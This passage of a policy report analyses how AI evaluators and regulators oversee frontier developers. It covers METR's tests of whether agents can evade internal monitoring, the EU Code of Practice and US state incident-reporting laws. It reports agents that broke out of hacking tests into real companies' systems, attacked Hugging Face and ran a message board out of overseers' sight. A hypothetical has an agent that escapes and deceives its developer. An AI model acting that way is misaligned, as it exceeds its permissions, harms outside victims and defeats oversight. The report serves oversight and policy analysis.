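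| Arrangement | Time inside | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, published in March | Three weeks | Can an agent evade the monitors? |
| Investigating the attack on Hugging Face, published in August | Six days | What did the agents do, and why? |
| Attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October | Three weeks | Can an agent evade the monitors? |
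| Measuring acceleration at Anthropic, published in November | Eleven weeks | How fast is progress, and what drives it? |
| Embedded evaluators, proposed in September | Continuing | Whatever arises |

METR reports that both attempts to defeat internal monitoring found new vulnerabilities. A short visit suits this kind of test, because one successful evasion proves a weakness, but it is less suited to measuring a rate of progress. The acceleration began around October 2025, and the public learned of METR's estimate 13 months later. An evaluator already inside could have added each unreleased model to the chart as it finished training, and wouldn't have had to spend the first weeks working out what data existed.

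Permanent access also has a drawback, because an evaluator that depends on a company for data and daily cooperation may hesitate to embarrass it. METR limits its financial dependence by relying on donations, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments. It also contradicted Anthropic's public account, which is some evidence of independence, although Anthropic may have welcomed a finding of rapid progress just before it sold shares.

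An outside group that holds a company's secrets also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but such incidents give companies a reason to keep their most valuable data on their own computers and have evaluators work on site.

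More access for METR won't help the public much if Anthropic can still redact the evidence afterwards. Before the work starts, they could agree on a few results that Anthropic can't redact, such as the estimated speed-up with its interval and whether a threshold has been crossed. They could also name a government body to receive the full report. Anthropic could then keep its training methods secret, and someone other than METR could check whether the redacted evidence supports the 80% figure.

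## Duties to forecast, test, monitor and report: the EU Code of Practice and US law

METR had access to Anthropic under a private agreement, which also let Anthropic redact what METR published. In the European Union, developers that follow an official code of practice send unredacted reports to a public authority, the European Commission's AI Office. The code also covers forecasts, tests and monitoring, so it is the closest official counterpart to the scheme that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023.

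### The Code, stage by stage

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplements the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Developers that sign it must consider at least four dangers: large-scale hacking, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

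Each developer starts by writing a safety framework that divides every danger into measurable tiers, much like the capability thresholds in earlier sections. The developer then forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions. It may use forecasts made jointly with other developers.

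This improves on a policy that only describes what happens once a model crosses a threshold. But developers don't have to compare their past estimates with what happened. The closest requirement is that their safety margins account for how accurate similar assessments have been. Developers must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between annual reviews.

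During development, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a widening of access. Google DeepMind's old rule of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute would be one example. The Code sets no interval, so a developer could choose triggers too far apart to give much warning.

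Before release, the developer carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The testers must put at least as much effort into eliciting the model's capabilities as the relevant attackers could. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, though it was not testing under the Code.

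The developer puts the results in a "Model Report" and sends it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and which developments would undermine that conclusion. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can look for the kind of shortcut that Glazunov and Brand found. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days late. The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

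Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer generally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

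Monitoring after release can include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, privacy-preserving analysis of requests, and searches of public forums and known malware. The developer uses the results to decide whether its Model Report is still correct, and normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Under the Code, this monitoring begins when a model goes on the market, so it would not have covered the OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face. Incident reporting, however, applies throughout a model's life, with deadlines that depend on the harm.

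| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is later than for a network intrusion, probably because others can still act to contain an intrusion and because it can take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it. An analysis of the causes can follow. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

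The deadline runs from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. The deadline limits only the time between discovery and report. Signatories must also look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, but a developer with poor monitoring may still take months to discover one.

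### What is binding

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires all developers of these models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code describes in detail how they can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

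OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny, but following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that they have obeyed the law.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. The experts who led the drafting say they wrote for about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to adjust it and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The two requests are connected because a small office that receives hundreds of long reports will be able to review few of them carefully.

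The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can demand documents, fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and run its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

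### California and New York

The United States has no federal equivalent. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which it based on California's law. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's rules.

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
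|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, in general | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds |
| What they report | Risk framework, Model Reports and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Critical safety incidents, and disclosure statements |
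| To whom | AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How soon after an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| What the public sees | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Developers' frameworks and a report on each new model, and anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 | Developers' frameworks and a report on each new model, and the office's yearly reports from 2028 |
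| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws give the public more information than the Code does, but they give the regulator less. A Californian can read a developer's framework, but the state doesn't receive the full test results that the AI Office gets. Neither state requires a dated forecast of dangerous capabilities. California does require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. The Code's monitoring rules don't cover this internal use.

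The state laws face some legal uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but New York's governor and legislature removed that clause during negotiations. The remaining duties are mainly to plan, disclose and report.

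### One intrusion under each set of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, during a hacking test, an agent leaves its test environment and enters the systems of a company in France. It copies some internal files, but nobody is hurt. The developer discovers the intrusion on 8 March.

Under the Code, this would be a cyberattack in which a model took part. If the developer considers the breach serious, its first report is due by 13 March. But the AI Act may not apply. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test and affects the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face. No court has decided the question. The Commission would have a stronger case if the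 agent used a model that was already on sale.

The second difficulty is the definition of a serious incident. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, but the Act's definition, which takes precedence, concerns deaths, serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. A breach in which someone copies a few files might therefore not qualify.

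In California and New York, the developer would probably not have to file a report. Both states define a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or a catastrophic risk that materialises, meaning that more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or that damage exceeds $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to bring out such deception, but that exception would not necessarily cover an ordinary hacking test.

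The table shows how the deadline changes with the details, assuming that the AI Act applies and that the breach is serious.

| What the agent did | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied files only | 13 March | No report | No report |
| Also deceived its developer, showing increased catastrophic risk | 13 March | 23 March | 11 March |
| Also escaped its developer's control and injured someone | 13 March | 23 March | 11 March |
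| The same, with more lives in imminent danger | 13 March | 9 March | 9 March |

The state laws apply to anyone who trains a large enough model, so they clearly cover unreleased models, but they leave out most intrusions. The Code includes serious intrusions, but it is disputed whether the EU can enforce it for unreleased models. An incident like the one at Hugging Face could therefore fall outside both.

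None of these reports would go to the French company, though other laws, such as those on personal data, might require the developer to notify the company. For days, Hugging Face could not find out whose model had attacked it. Requiring developers to notify the victim as well as the regulator would be an improvement and would add little work, since the Code already requires them to identify the victim in their report.

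### Testing by agreement

American and British government testers depend on developers' consent. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), has arrangements with five developers. The first two, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release.

The White House added a framework for testing advanced models’ hacking abilities before release, but developers can decline to take part. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials completed the framework by the deadline set in an executive order of 2 June, and that talks on the next steps were under way in early August.

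UK AISI is in a similar position. The drafters of the EU Code praised it for recruiting experts from leading AI companies but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. In autumn 2026 it went without access to unreleased models, but by late October it was examining new ones again. During the interruption it had no legal right to demand a model, and a developer could have released one without showing it to the institute.

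Still, UK AISI produced the most informative public tests of hacking ability in 2026. Developers have reasons to cooperate, because the institute finds faults they may have missed and customers value its approval. A regulator with the power to demand access to a model wouldn't necessarily have staff who could test it as well.

### First reports and first questions

The Commission published a template for serious-incident reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). On 7 September 2026, it confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI, whose agents had filled a disused German wiki with messages. It did not say when the report had arrived or which article of the Act it came under.

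Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to file the report, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and there was no obvious serious harm to property. From the circumstances, Hennis infers two plausible reasons why OpenAI may have filed anyway. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just said that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the rules would have looked bad. The case suggests that the reporting threshold is not always the main obstacle to disclosure. Hennis, citing Reuters, says OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

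The wiki may be better described as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Hennis finds three measures in the Code that use near misses to help a developer identify risks or decide whether to revise its framework or Model Report. A fourth measure requires reports on serious incidents to include any related patterns found by monitoring, such as data on near misses. Signatories therefore have to pay attention to near misses but don't have to report them separately. Under this rule, OpenAI's discovery of its agents' message board in May would probably have stayed inside the company, although it was the earliest warning of the July attack.

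The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation into agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

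A month later, Virkkunen said the first requests had been more general. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent specific questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. The companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

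The Commission was still trying to count the incidents more than three months after it gained its powers and almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. That is slow compared with a five-day deadline. But without the power to request information, it might not have got a count at all, and journalists would have remained its main source for the cases that companies left out.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

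Experts favoured incident reporting before any of these rules had been tried. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as most effective, with 70% to 91% agreeing that these would work, depending on the danger. For outside audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. These figures reflect opinions about likely effects.

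The main argument for requiring companies to disclose incidents is that the company disclosing bears most of the cost while others get much of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disclosure costs a developer $20 million in lost business and saves other companies $100 million. Society gains from the disclosure, but a developer that considers only its own profits will not disclose the incident.

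A large enough fine changes this calculation. Under a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, disclosure becomes cheaper once the chance of detection and punishment exceeds 1.7%. California's maximum of $1 million would not be enough even if the state were certain to find out. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though a developer that hides an incident also risks its reputation. The state penalties are so small compared with these companies' revenues that their deterrent effect must come mainly from embarrassment.

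Legal duties can also have bad effects. If a duty applies only once a developer is aware of an event, the developer can avoid the duty by not looking too closely. Companies may ask lawyers whether an event meets the legal definition before they ask engineers what the event means. They may also report so much that a small office can't find the important cases. Voluntary testing avoids some of these problems because testers and developers can discuss weak or embarrassing evidence without deciding whether it meets a legal definition.

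A good division would make minimum duties compulsory and leave detailed investigation to cooperation. One such duty would be to tell a regulator and the victim whenever a model enters outside systems without authorisation, whether or not it is on the market. Extending the Code's protection for serious-incident reports to near misses would also help, because reporting one would then not be an admission of fault. Good testing is harder to compel, because a reluctant developer can hand over a model but withhold the tools and advice that bring out its full ability. A legal right of access would still be useful if cooperation failed, as it did for a time in Britain.

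### Pooling warnings

A report is more useful if other developers learn from it in time. Suppose a new kind of failure has a 20% chance of appearing at any one company in a given quarter. A company that relies on its own experience will wait 15 months on average for its first warning. If five companies share their warnings, and the failures are independent, at least one company has a 67% chance of seeing the failure in a given quarter, and the average wait falls to about four and a half months.

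A timely warning about the intrusions that began in Anthropic's tests in April 2026 would have given OpenAI and UK AISI more than two months to check their own test environments. But members of a pool can share only the incidents they notice, so they would still need monitoring.

Pooling also multiplies false alarms. If each of the five companies issues two a month, every member has ten to check. A practical system therefore needs a low threshold for telling a small group of specialists and a higher one for asking every company to act. The specialists could look for the same weak signal at several companies before alerting them all, though companies using the same tests may all make the same mistake.

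The AI Office already has much of the necessary information, because it receives forecasts, Model Reports and serious-incident reports from every signatory. The Code also requires developers to consider relevant information that the AI Office passes on to them. The drafters of the safety chapter proposed a unit to follow developments at the most advanced companies, because nobody in the office had that job at the time. They wanted the office to share what it learned with other governments while protecting trade secrets.

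The forecasts would be harder to combine than the incidents because each developer defines its own risk tiers. One company's "tier 3" in hacking may require a much less capable model than another's. The AI Office could ask all developers by what date they expect a model to pass a common test, such as a cyber range like Zero Energy with active defenders. It could then publish the median and spread without revealing any company's plans, and check each forecast when its date arrived.

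Companies have good reasons to be careful about what they share. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker, and a forecast of a new ability could reveal a training method to a competitor. Most warnings don't need that much detail. In April 2026, other testers would have needed to know only that agents in hacking tests had reached real companies through a badly configured environment, and that they should check their own environments.
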